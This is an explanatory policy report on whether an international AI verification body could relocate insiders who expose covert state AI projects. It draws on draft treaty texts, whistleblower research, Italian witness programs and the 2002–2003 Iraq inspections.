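# Could an international AI verification body run or borrow a relocation program for insiders?

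## Why AI verification would need insiders, and what relocation involves

An international verification body checks whether states keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors visit declared sites, account for the material there and look for signs of anything a government has not declared. Researchers have proposed a similar inspectorate for artificial intelligence, which would count AI chips, check what data centers compute and search for projects that a state has hidden. Their proposals rely partly on insiders, people whose work gives them direct knowledge of an AI project or a violation, such as engineers, officials, suppliers and data-center workers.

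An insider who exposes a government's secret project takes a large risk, because that government (the home state) runs the police and the courts and usually issues the insider's passport. Some proposals therefore promise relocation, in which another country (the receiving state) would admit the insider, and usually close family, and give them legal residence and support. A verification body could try to run its own relocation program or borrow one from states that already resettle people at risk.

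### No AI inspectorate exists yet

As of December 2026, no international AI verification body exists, and no states are publicly negotiating one. The body with the closest name is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its functions include matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development, but not inspection, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law. The agreement also limits the organisation to civilian AI. Magliveras found no discussion at the United Nations of a treaty regulating AI.

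In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel gives each government only the information the other chooses to disclose. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff this channel or which incidents would count, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

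Two days later President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while President Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but AsiaOne's summary of the interview includes no means of checking this (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out several approaches to verification the two countries might use, and concluded that arrangements acceptable to both still need research and testing.

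### What only insiders would know

The case for insiders depends on what an agreement would forbid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, whatever its scale.

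A hidden data center is probably the easiest violation to catch from outside, because thousands of chips need a building, a lot of electricity and a supplier. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret sites. It argues that covert data centers may be hard to detect and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites. Tracking would miss chips that smugglers diverted or that a state acquired before tracking began, but the people who installed those chips would know where they are.

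Inspectors can count the chips in a known data center, but they would struggle to detect undeclared training there, because a chip running a forbidden job looks much like one running a permitted job. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption could distinguish the two when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive. The technical alternatives are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that monitor physical signals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that states could likely circumvent these until research makes substantial progress. Three of the six possible layers of verification they list depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence. Those three need comparatively little preparation. Verification of an agreement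 signed in the next few years would have to rely heavily on human sources.

Banned research is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, draws on an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the 2024 models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 operations. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Eight chips is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored, and 10^21 operations is a tenth of the level at which training would need approval. A small team could therefore break the research ban without breaking either limit, and the only evidence would be some files and the team's memories.

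Two things weaken the argument. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, as Scher points out, so a serious covert project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Second, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, which would leave fewer researchers who could report a violation. Technicians, chip suppliers and the officials who approved the budget would remain, but they would know less about the project's purpose.

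Researchers disagree about how much insiders would reveal. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programs is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are.

### What the proposals promise insiders

Scher's catalog lists 28 ways of verifying research restrictions, with whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. The entry on whistleblowers recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, and strong incentives. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The entry's one sentence on asylum suggests that guarantees covering the whistleblower's family may also encourage reporting.

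Scher lists interviews as a separate mechanism and suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee them, to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. That safeguard would silence most insiders, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a secret project in front of the government that runs it. Asking to speak alone also attracts attention, unless inspectors see so many staff in private that one more meeting doesn't stand out. Baker and colleagues take state pressure more seriously. They want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and non-public, and they outline options for protecting whistleblowers from state suppression.

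The most specific promise is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. In the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article X covers anyone who in good faith gives the treaty's agency or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited research or false declarations. The article forbids retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment and violence, and voids any contract that would stop a protected disclosure. The ban on retaliation also protects family members and close associates who helped the insider or whom the disclosure puts at risk. Parties must "offer asylum or humanitarian protection" to covered insiders and their families, issue them safe-conduct papers for the journey, and work together to keep the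 route secure.

This duty is set out in a single sentence, but on paper it is strong. It is stronger than the clauses in older treaties against corruption and organised crime, under which states need only consider agreements on relocating witnesses.

### What Article X leaves open

The duty falls on "Parties" in general, so no particular state has to admit any particular person. Each government can reply that another is better placed because it is closer, richer or less exposed to retaliation by the home state. The clause, read literally, also binds the home state, which cannot give its own citizen asylum from itself.

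*Article X* also doesn't say who decides which insiders qualify. Coverage depends on "good faith" and "credible information", and the agency and a receiving state could easily disagree about whether the same person meets those terms. If the agency's finding bound the state, the state would give up some control over immigration, but if it didn't, the agency could make no firm promise to an insider. A state would also want to know whether an applicant is a planted informant, sent by a government to mislead the agency or learn its methods, or a fabricator who invents information for personal gain, but the article doesn't assign anyone to investigate this.

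The whistleblower provisions open by mentioning "protections, incentives, and assistance", but they also lack any payment, budget or cost-sharing rule. The asylum clause mentions only families, omitting the insider's close associates, whom the retaliation clause covers.

Every state might also refuse to offer asylum. The treaty expressly classes two kinds of conduct as violations, mistreating a whistleblower and disclosing a protected identity, and makes both subject to the enforcement provisions in Article XI. It has no such provision for failing to offer asylum. A refusal would presumably still breach the treaty, but if thirty governments each declined the same family, it would be hard to determine which was at fault, and the family would have nowhere to go in the meantime.

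The agreement's governance makes a refusal or a leak more likely. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China. Under Article X, a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs a majority of the council. With two members, that means both must agree, so the accused state could block an inspection that an insider had taken serious risks to bring about. An insider from either country would also be reporting to an organisation that their own government helps to run.

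Gaps like these are normal in a draft, and treaties often state a duty and leave later instruments to specify how it will be carried out. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as a direction for research and policy, and accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. But an insider deciding whether to speak needs to know how the duty would be carried out.

### Four kinds of protection

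Lawyers and officials use "protection" for several arrangements with different purposes. The most common is protection from retaliation at work, which lets an employee who reports wrongdoing challenge a dismissal or claim compensation. It works when the state is willing to side with the employee against the employer, but in the cases that matter most to an AI inspectorate, the state is the wrongdoer or is shielding the wrongdoer.

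To qualify for asylum under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an applicant must be outside the home country and have a well-founded fear of persecution on one of five grounds, such as political opinion. The usefulness of the applicant's information is irrelevant. An AI insider could fail either condition, because the engineers who most need help are still inside the country, and the home state will describe any case against them as an ordinary prosecution for revealing secrets.

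Witness protection serves criminal justice. Police or a court guard people whose testimony is needed at trial, and in serious cases move them and change their names. An insider's report might lead to an inspection and a diplomatic quarrel but no trial, and the usual reason for admitting someone to such a program would then be missing.

Defector resettlement is the closest practical model for relocating AI insiders, since intelligence services know how to bring a family out of a hostile country and set it up in a new one. They do this at their discretion, in exchange for information that they expect to hear first. An insider who leaves this way looks like a spy to the home state, and the verification body may look like a recruiter. A relocation program for AI insiders would need to combine the lawful residence that asylum gives with the expertise of a defector program, for people who may never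 appear in court.

### The stages of a relocation

Suppose an engineer at an undeclared data center decides to report it. The engineer first has to reach the verification body through a channel the home state does not watch. The body then has to learn enough to judge the report without creating a record that exposes the engineer.

The next stage is first safety, the days or weeks before departure. The engineer may need a plausible reason to travel or a place to hide, but most of all needs the body to delay acting on the report. Under *Article X*, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call. Its officials can infer from the choice of site that somebody talked, and if few people knew about the site, they have few suspects. During those hours, officials of any signatory state may inspect people leaving the site, and the article does not exclude officials of the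 home state. The engineer therefore needs to be out before the agency calls the inspection.

The engineer's family has to leave too, because the home state can use relatives who stay behind to pressure the engineer. Investigators usually leave full vetting until everyone is across the border, when they can question the engineer at length and compare the account with other evidence. The receiving state therefore has to let people in before it is sure who they are, and it may insist on temporary admission until the vetting ends.

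The family then needs legal status, which means a lasting residence permit, and identity and travel papers if the home state cancels their passports. Settlement involves housing, schools, a new language and work. Work poses an unusual problem because an agreement that restricts AI research may bar a relocated researcher from their only profession. Long-term support covers security, health care and income, and it can run for decades because the danger may last as long as the government that the insider exposed.

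A verification body could organise relocation in three ways. It could build its own protection unit, whose staff would assess threats, arrange travel and support families, although only a state could admit insiders and their families to its territory. It could sign relocation agreements, in which states set out in advance how they will handle its requests, as the International Criminal Court does for witnesses. Or it could place insiders in the resettlement programs that national intelligence and police services already run for defectors and witnesses.

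## Whether protection and rewards make insiders report

A relocation program helps a verification body only if it persuades some insiders to report when they would otherwise have stayed silent. Economists have studied similar decisions by employees who expose fraud and Italian mafia members who testify against their associates. Rewards and protection both appear to increase reporting, but nearly all the evidence comes from people who risked their careers rather than their freedom or their lives.

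### A model of the decision

Suppose that silence is worth 0 to an insider, and that reporting can end in two ways. With probability q the relocation works. The insider then bears S, the cost of a relocated life, and receives R, a reward that the body pays only on success. With probability 1 − q the home state catches the insider, who bears C, the cost of capture. In both cases the insider gains D, the moral value of having reported. S and C are negative numbers. The insider reports if

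q(S + R) + (1 − q)C + D > 0

Let S = −20, C = −1000 and D = 60, so that capture is fifty times worse than exile. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With no reward, the condition becomes 980q > 940, so the insider reports only if q exceeds about 0.96, which means at most a one-in-25 chance of capture. A reward of 100 lowers the threshold to about 0.87, or a one-in-eight chance of capture. A reward of 900 would lower it to 0.5.

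With stakes like these, small improvements in safety are worth a lot of money to the insider. If q is 0.9 and there is no reward, one extra percentage point of safety is worth 9.8, about as much as a promise of 11 in cash.

A reward matters far more to someone who risks only a job. If C is −100 and the other numbers stay the same, a reward of 100 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.22. Most published research is about people in roughly this position, so it probably overstates how much a reward would influence an engineer who faces prison.

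Protection alone doesn't give an insider a reason to report, though. If D is only 10 and there is no reward, the insider is better off staying silent, even if relocation is perfectly safe. D may also depend on what the insider expects the body to do with the report. An engineer who expects the accused state to block the inspection has less moral reason to take the risk.

The q in the formula is the insider's own estimate, which may differ from the true odds. Insiders would have little evidence except what happened to earlier insiders, so news of a single broken promise could lower every insider's q.

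The model leaves out anonymous reporting, in which the insider stays at work and hopes that nobody finds out who talked. Many people would prefer that to exile. For them, relocation would be insurance in case their anonymity failed.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Employees are an important source of information about corporate fraud, though detecting it is not usually their job. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed 6.6 percent. An earlier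 draft of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) put the employees' share at 19 percent.

The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many stayed hidden because every employee kept quiet. That number matters more to an AI inspectorate.

The same research offers some evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often use this law. In the published version of the study, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

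This comparison suggests that rewards encourage employees to report, but it isn't an experiment. The reward may explain only part of the gap, because health care fraud often consists of false bills, which many employees can see and understand. Among the whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for reporting the fraud.

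Accounting researchers later built a database of False Claims Act suits from federal court records and found that stronger financial incentives led to more suits. The government also investigated for longer and joined or settled a larger share of the cases. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, the government would probably have dropped them sooner and joined fewer.

Those studies concern R. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses changes in state unemployment benefits to isolate the effect of retaliation. Higher benefits make dismissal less painful but pay nothing for a report. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety. This is the closest the corporate research comes to testing protection alone, and it supports the idea that people report more when the worst outcome becomes less bad. But the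 employees could collect these benefits in their own country, under a government that wasn't hostile to them, so the result may not apply to insiders who would have to relocate.

A whistleblower program can also deter violations without anyone using it, if potential violators expect someone to talk. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes how Heemin Lee tested for this effect by comparing companies under different whistleblower laws. Berger and Lee (2022) then studied the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's reward program. Their comparison group was companies that already faced similar rewards under state law, for which the act changed little. Among the newly exposed companies, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to that group.

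Deterrence might be the larger benefit of a relocation program for AI insiders too. A government that fears leaks has to make its project smaller and slower, or abandon it. But outsiders would have trouble seeing this benefit, because a program would receive no reports if it deterred every violation or if nobody trusted it.

### What the SEC pays, and to whom

Scher recommends the SEC's program as a model. It pays awards only to people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. In fiscal 2026, the SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

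The SEC's annual total for whistleblower awards varies widely. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts it at $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024. In 2025 it was just over $60 million, shared among 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

A person deciding whether to report can't count on a reward. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and granted them to about one in seven of those whose claims it decided. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 it denied all 24 claims, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Some of the rejected claimants had given the SEC nothing it used, so a genuine insider's odds are better than one in seven. But one whistleblower in 2025 identified key witnesses and saved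 investigators significant time, and still received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money in the case.

This uncertainty weakens a reward. If the insider in the model expects only a one-in-seven chance of receiving the 100 after a successful relocation, the threshold for q falls from 0.96 to about 0.95, instead of to 0.87. A smaller payment that the body guarantees on arrival could persuade more people than a large one that depends on the outcome of an investigation.

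Several of the SEC's rules would fit AI insiders badly. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed entirely by penalties collected from violators. An AI inspectorate would probably have no power to fine a government, so its members would have to fund the rewards. The SEC also reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Most AI insiders would have worked on the project they expose, and reductions for participation would fall hardest on those who know the most. The SEC reduced eight more awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. An AI insider may have a good reason to wait, such as getting children out of the country first.

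### False reports, wasted tips and moral motives

Critics of rewards worry first about false reports. A program can attract many useless ones, as the SEC's has. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. But tips from two senders are easy to recognise and set aside, and the SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards. It barred five in fiscal 2025. Dyck and colleagues found in the False Claims Act data that rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits.

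These results ease concerns about cash rewards more than concerns about relocation. Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone can independently confirm their allegations. An insider in danger can't wait for that confirmation, so the chance of residence in a safe country might attract people who have nothing to report.

Another objection is that more tips may not lead to more detection. The SEC received about 3,000 tips in fiscal 2012, the program's first full year, and filed 734 enforcement actions. In fiscal 2025 it received about 15,000 tips, not counting those from the two prolific senders. Yet it filed only 348 actions in fiscal 2026, with orders for $1.095 billion in monetary relief (SEC 2026).

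The tips may still have been useful, because the number of actions also depends on the agency's staff and on what its leaders choose to pursue. Berger and Lee's result is a better test because it concerns the likelihood of fraud itself. Still, the figures show that reporting and enforcement can move in opposite directions. An AI inspectorate with few inspectors, or with a council that refuses to authorise inspections, could receive excellent reports without acting on them.

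Rewards might also crowd out moral motives. Someone who would have reported from conscience may feel that accepting money turns the act into a sale, so D falls as R rises. Whether this makes reports less likely depends on the size of the reward. If any payment reduced D in the model from 60 to 0, a reward of 100 would still lower the threshold from 0.96 to about 0.93. A reward of less than about 63 would raise it, making reports less likely than if the body had offered nothing.

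*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory test of whether rewards crowd out other motives for reporting. Participants could report law-breaking that benefited a firm and harmed the public. The researchers varied whether a report earned money and whether other people could express approval or disapproval of it. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out the motives connected with social approval. The prospect of social judgment increased reporting when the public knew more about the harm and reduced it when the public knew less. If this holds outside the laboratory, insiders would be more willing to report AI violations that ordinary people understand to be dangerous.

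Interviews with real whistleblowers also suggest that moral motives survive. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* reports interviews with 26 people who had brought such cases under the False Claims Act. All of them said the reward had not motivated them to take part. They cited integrity, public safety, justice and protecting themselves from blame. People who have received a large payment have a reason to play down its importance, so their answers are weak evidence that money doesn't matter. They are better evidence that D is substantial for the kind of person who reports.

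### AI whistleblower laws and the border

Lawmakers have begun to protect AI employees specifically. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to reports made to an international inspectorate.

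The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees from dismissal, demotion and other retaliation. From August 2026, it applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act. However, it does not override the rules on classified information, and a government's secret AI project would almost certainly be classified.

Laws like these don't give foreign insiders visas or restrain foreign security services, so an engineer on a covert project in Shanghai gains nothing from California's law. An American engineer on a classified project could still go to prison for disclosing secrets to an international body, unless the United States had changed its secrecy laws when it joined the agreement.

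### People who risk prison or death

Of these studies, only the Italian mafia research looks at people who could be killed for talking. Since 1991, Italian law has offered amnesties, protection and financial benefits to former mafia members who cooperate with prosecutors, with the aim of breaking omertà, the mafia's code of silence.

Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2009), in *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption*, modelled the bargain between the state and a potential witness. They found that the best size of amnesty depends partly on how well the protection program works, how reliable the witnesses are, how closely the criminals stick together, and how much help they get from outsiders such as corrupt officials.

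In *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, Piccolo, Immordino and colleagues compared Italian data from before and after the 1991 law. Their results suggest that the program strengthened deterrence and helped prosecutors, and that how well it worked depended on the efficiency of the courts. An AI inspectorate has no courts of its own, but the equivalent would be how quickly it can turn a report into an inspection and a finding.

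The number of witnesses was a poor measure of success. Acconcia and colleagues predicted that conviction rates would be lower when more people talked, and the available evidence was consistent with that. A verification body could therefore misjudge its program if it measured success by how many insiders it relocated.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the witness program's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. The mafia murdered the prosecutors Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992, and the state responded with a wide crackdown that included harsher prison conditions for mafia members. The crackdown probably caused some of the improvement.

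Many Mafia witnesses were also already under arrest and faced long sentences, which gave them a reason to talk that most AI insiders lack. If silence is worth −300 instead of 0 because it means prison, the threshold in the model falls from 0.96 to about 0.65, even without a reward. An engineer with a good salary and no criminal charges has nothing comparable to escape. A verification body also cannot offer an amnesty, because only the home state can pardon a crime under its own law.

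The government's role differs too. A mafia witness in Italy can walk into a police station and the state protects them from then on, while an AI insider has to avoid the police until their family is abroad. The AI insider's q would therefore be lower, even if protection after arrival were equally good.

People report more when the risks fall and the rewards rise. This probably holds for insiders at secret AI projects too, since there is no obvious reason why it would stop being true when the risks are extreme. But nobody can use the SEC's awards or Italy's witnesses to predict how many engineers would report such a project.

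### How many insiders there would be

Even if each insider is very unlikely to report, a project with enough of them may not stay secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini in the developers' own lists. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure.

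If n people know about a violation and each reports with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for several group sizes.

| People who know about the violation | If 1 in 100 would report | If 1 in 1,000 would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (all listed Gemini contributors) | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 287 (all listed GPT-4 contributors) | 94% | 25% |
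| 85 (GPT-4 "core contributors") | 57% | 8% |
| 30 (a small covert team) | 26% | 3% |

If a relocation program raised the share of insiders willing to report from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a project the size of GPT-4 would probably be exposed, whereas without the program it would probably stay secret. A project with a team of thirty would probably stay secret even with the program.

The true chances are probably lower than those in the table, which assume that each insider decides independently whether to report. A government chooses the staff of a secret project for their loyalty and watches them all, and they all hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who talked. If none of the first fifty would report, the next fifty probably wouldn't either.

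The contributor lists are also only a rough guide to who would know, because they omit construction workers, maintenance and security staff, chip suppliers and procurement officers, many of whom could recognise an undeclared data center. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, both part of the AI supply chain, have around 100,000 employees each.

For other violations, the group is much smaller. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring built into the chips would probably need hardware security researchers. Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that there are 100 to 200 of these researchers in the United States and at least 200 in Europe, and said that the leading American groups know one another. The verification body might be able to contact most of the leading researchers.

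Compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their own task requires, further shrinks the pool of insiders who could report a violation. An engineer who improves training code may not know that the resulting model exceeds a legal limit. The body could partly make up for this by showing employees the parts of their employer's official declarations that concern their work. An engineer unaware of any violation could still notice that a training run used different data from what was declared, or that a team described as idle was working. Baker and colleagues propose checks of this kind but concede that enough compartmentalisation and loyalty might allow every accomplice to lie.

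The agreement would also reduce the number of insiders. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI today, and informally guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort devoted to such research to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. Fewer violations would mean fewer witnesses, and the people who continued despite a criminal penalty would be unusually committed to the work or unusually afraid to leave.

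Automation could shrink the pool of potential insiders more than any of this. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

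Neither figure measures how many people a project needs. A person who supervises an AI doing research still knows what the research is for, and the companies have so far used AI mainly to do more work. But a government that valued secrecy could use the same systems to employ fewer people. Suppose each contributor to a project the size of GPT-4 had a one in 100 chance of reporting it. If AI replaced a quarter of them, about 215 would remain, and the chance of at least one report would fall only from 94 to 88 percent. If it replaced nine-tenths, about 29 would remain, and the chance would fall to roughly 25 percent. OpenAI's agents did especially well at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79 percent of the time, and that is one of the jobs that would let a human employee see a secret run in progress.

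To offset the loss, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove that training or never include it, but the people who did so would know they were preparing to break the agreement. A relocation program would then need to reach those few people, who would probably be among the most closely watched on the project.

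## Reaching insiders and getting them out: the Iraq inspections of 2002–2003

In November 2002 the United Nations gave arms inspectors a power that an AI verification body would want: to take scientists and their families out of Iraq for interviews. Two months later the United States promised to resettle those scientists permanently. The arrangement had a strong legal basis and a rich sponsor, but apparently no scientist left Iraq under it.

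### The power to take people abroad

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. When inspections resumed in November 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work, and a newer body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), looked for the chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, led UNMOVIC.

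The inspectors' powers came from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002). Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give them "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wanted to interview. It allowed them to hold interviews "inside or outside of Iraq" and to "facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members outside of Iraq". They alone could decide whether an Iraqi official sat in. An earlier American draft would have barred Iraqi observers from these interviews.

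Other paragraphs of the resolution entitled the inspectors to the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programs and let them fly their own aircraft in and out. Iraq was legally bound to comply, and the Council had warned it of "serious consequences" if it didn't. No AI inspectorate is likely to get this much power over a major country, especially if its council can't act without the agreement of both the United States and China.

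But paragraph 5 covered only the journey out. It didn't oblige any state to admit the scientists, give them papers or pay for their upkeep. Five arms control specialists had pointed out the problem two weeks earlier in a letter to US senators, published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2002). They wrote that most scientists would not want to go home after an interview abroad and that "only states can grant asylum". They quoted Charles Duelfer, deputy head of the previous inspectorate, who believed that the inspectorate could have quickly accounted for Iraq's weapons programs if it had had 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits) to hand out.

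The letter also argued that resettling even a few dozen nuclear scientists would devastate Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear program. A home state could use the same argument against an AI inspectorate, since every researcher the inspectorate relocates to a rival country takes valuable skills along.

Under a letter annexed to the resolution, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the government office that dealt with the inspectors, was to supply escorts to help them reach sites and communicate with the people they wanted to interview. This was a more practical weakness because the government would know whom the inspectors were asking to see, even though they had a right to private access.

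### Blix's objections

Blix accepted that interviews were useful. At a press conference on 15 November, he said that most earlier ones had gone well, that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people interviewed, and that defectors had been a very important source. But he doubted whether inspectors could take people abroad if the government refused to let them go, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war.

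The inspectors could report a refusal to the Security Council, which might treat it as a breach. That would put pressure on Iraq, but a scientist turned back at the border would still be in the country, and the government would know about the attempt to leave.

In December Blix was blunter. "We are not going to abduct anybody," TIME quoted him as saying. "And we're not serving as a defection agency." UNMOVIC said it could not take anyone abroad who declined the invitation. This rule is reasonable, and any AI inspectorate would need it, but it lets a government keep its scientists from leaving without forbidding it, by frightening them into declining.

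British officials worried about what would happen to Iraqis after they left the country. In November the Foreign Office told Prime Minister Tony Blair that it understood Blix's concern about taking Iraqis out, perhaps with many relatives, and then "holding them perhaps indefinitely". According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Americans admitted that they had not "thought through all these points". Such a family could not safely go home and would have no right to settle anywhere else. Unless a government took them in, the inspectors would have to look after them.

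### Borrowing the American program

The Bush administration had argued since September that defecting scientists would probably be more useful than site inspections. Yet it resisted offering to resettle many of them and encouraged European allies to take the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis* reported that in January 2003, after Blix's complaints, the administration promised the UN that it would permanently resettle scientists who gave information about secret weapons programs. "Some family members" might also receive asylum. Britain and other allies offered to take a few scientists, but American officials expected the United States to take most.

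The administration also gave the inspectors a list of 80 to 100 names. It pressed Blix to start inviting about two dozen of these people to Cyprus, the inspectors' backup base, as early as the following week. American officials estimated that 18,000 scientists, engineers and technicians had worked on Iraq's banned weapons and that about 500 of them might know something significant.

US law already let the government admit useful informants, but only 100 people a year, including relatives. The two dozen scientists, with five relatives each, would have needed 144 places. One official told the newspaper that the government had other legal ways to grant residence, so the limit may not have been decisive. But a frightened family would find it hard to assess a promise that depended on unnamed legal mechanisms.

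Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter had introduced a bill in October 2002 to raise the number. The Senate passed it, but the House did not act before the session ended. The Senate passed a new version, the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003), on 20 March 2003, one day after the American attack on Iraq began (Agres, *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*). The House received the bill on 24 March and referred it to its Judiciary Committee. The bill tracker LegiList records no action after the bill's referral to the immigration subcommittee, so the act never became law.

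Its text is still a useful model of what a national program might demand. It would have admitted up to 500 scientists, not counting their relatives. Those relatives could include parents, married children and anyone else the Attorney General accepted, which would have largely addressed Blix's worry about extended families.

The scientists would have had few rights. The Attorney General would have decided each case in coordination with the Secretary of State and the CIA director, without court review. Scientists would have been admitted temporarily at first, and the Attorney General could later have chosen to grant them permanent residence. They would have had to report their whereabouts and give up most of their rights to contest deportation.

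The scientists would also have had to tell the US government everything they knew about Iraq's weapons programs. Under the bill, a scientist qualified by being someone who "may be willing" to talk to the inspectors, but the inspectors had no role in choosing who was admitted. A verification body that borrowed a program on these terms could recommend people but could not guarantee them anything, and those people would have to tell a national government what they knew.

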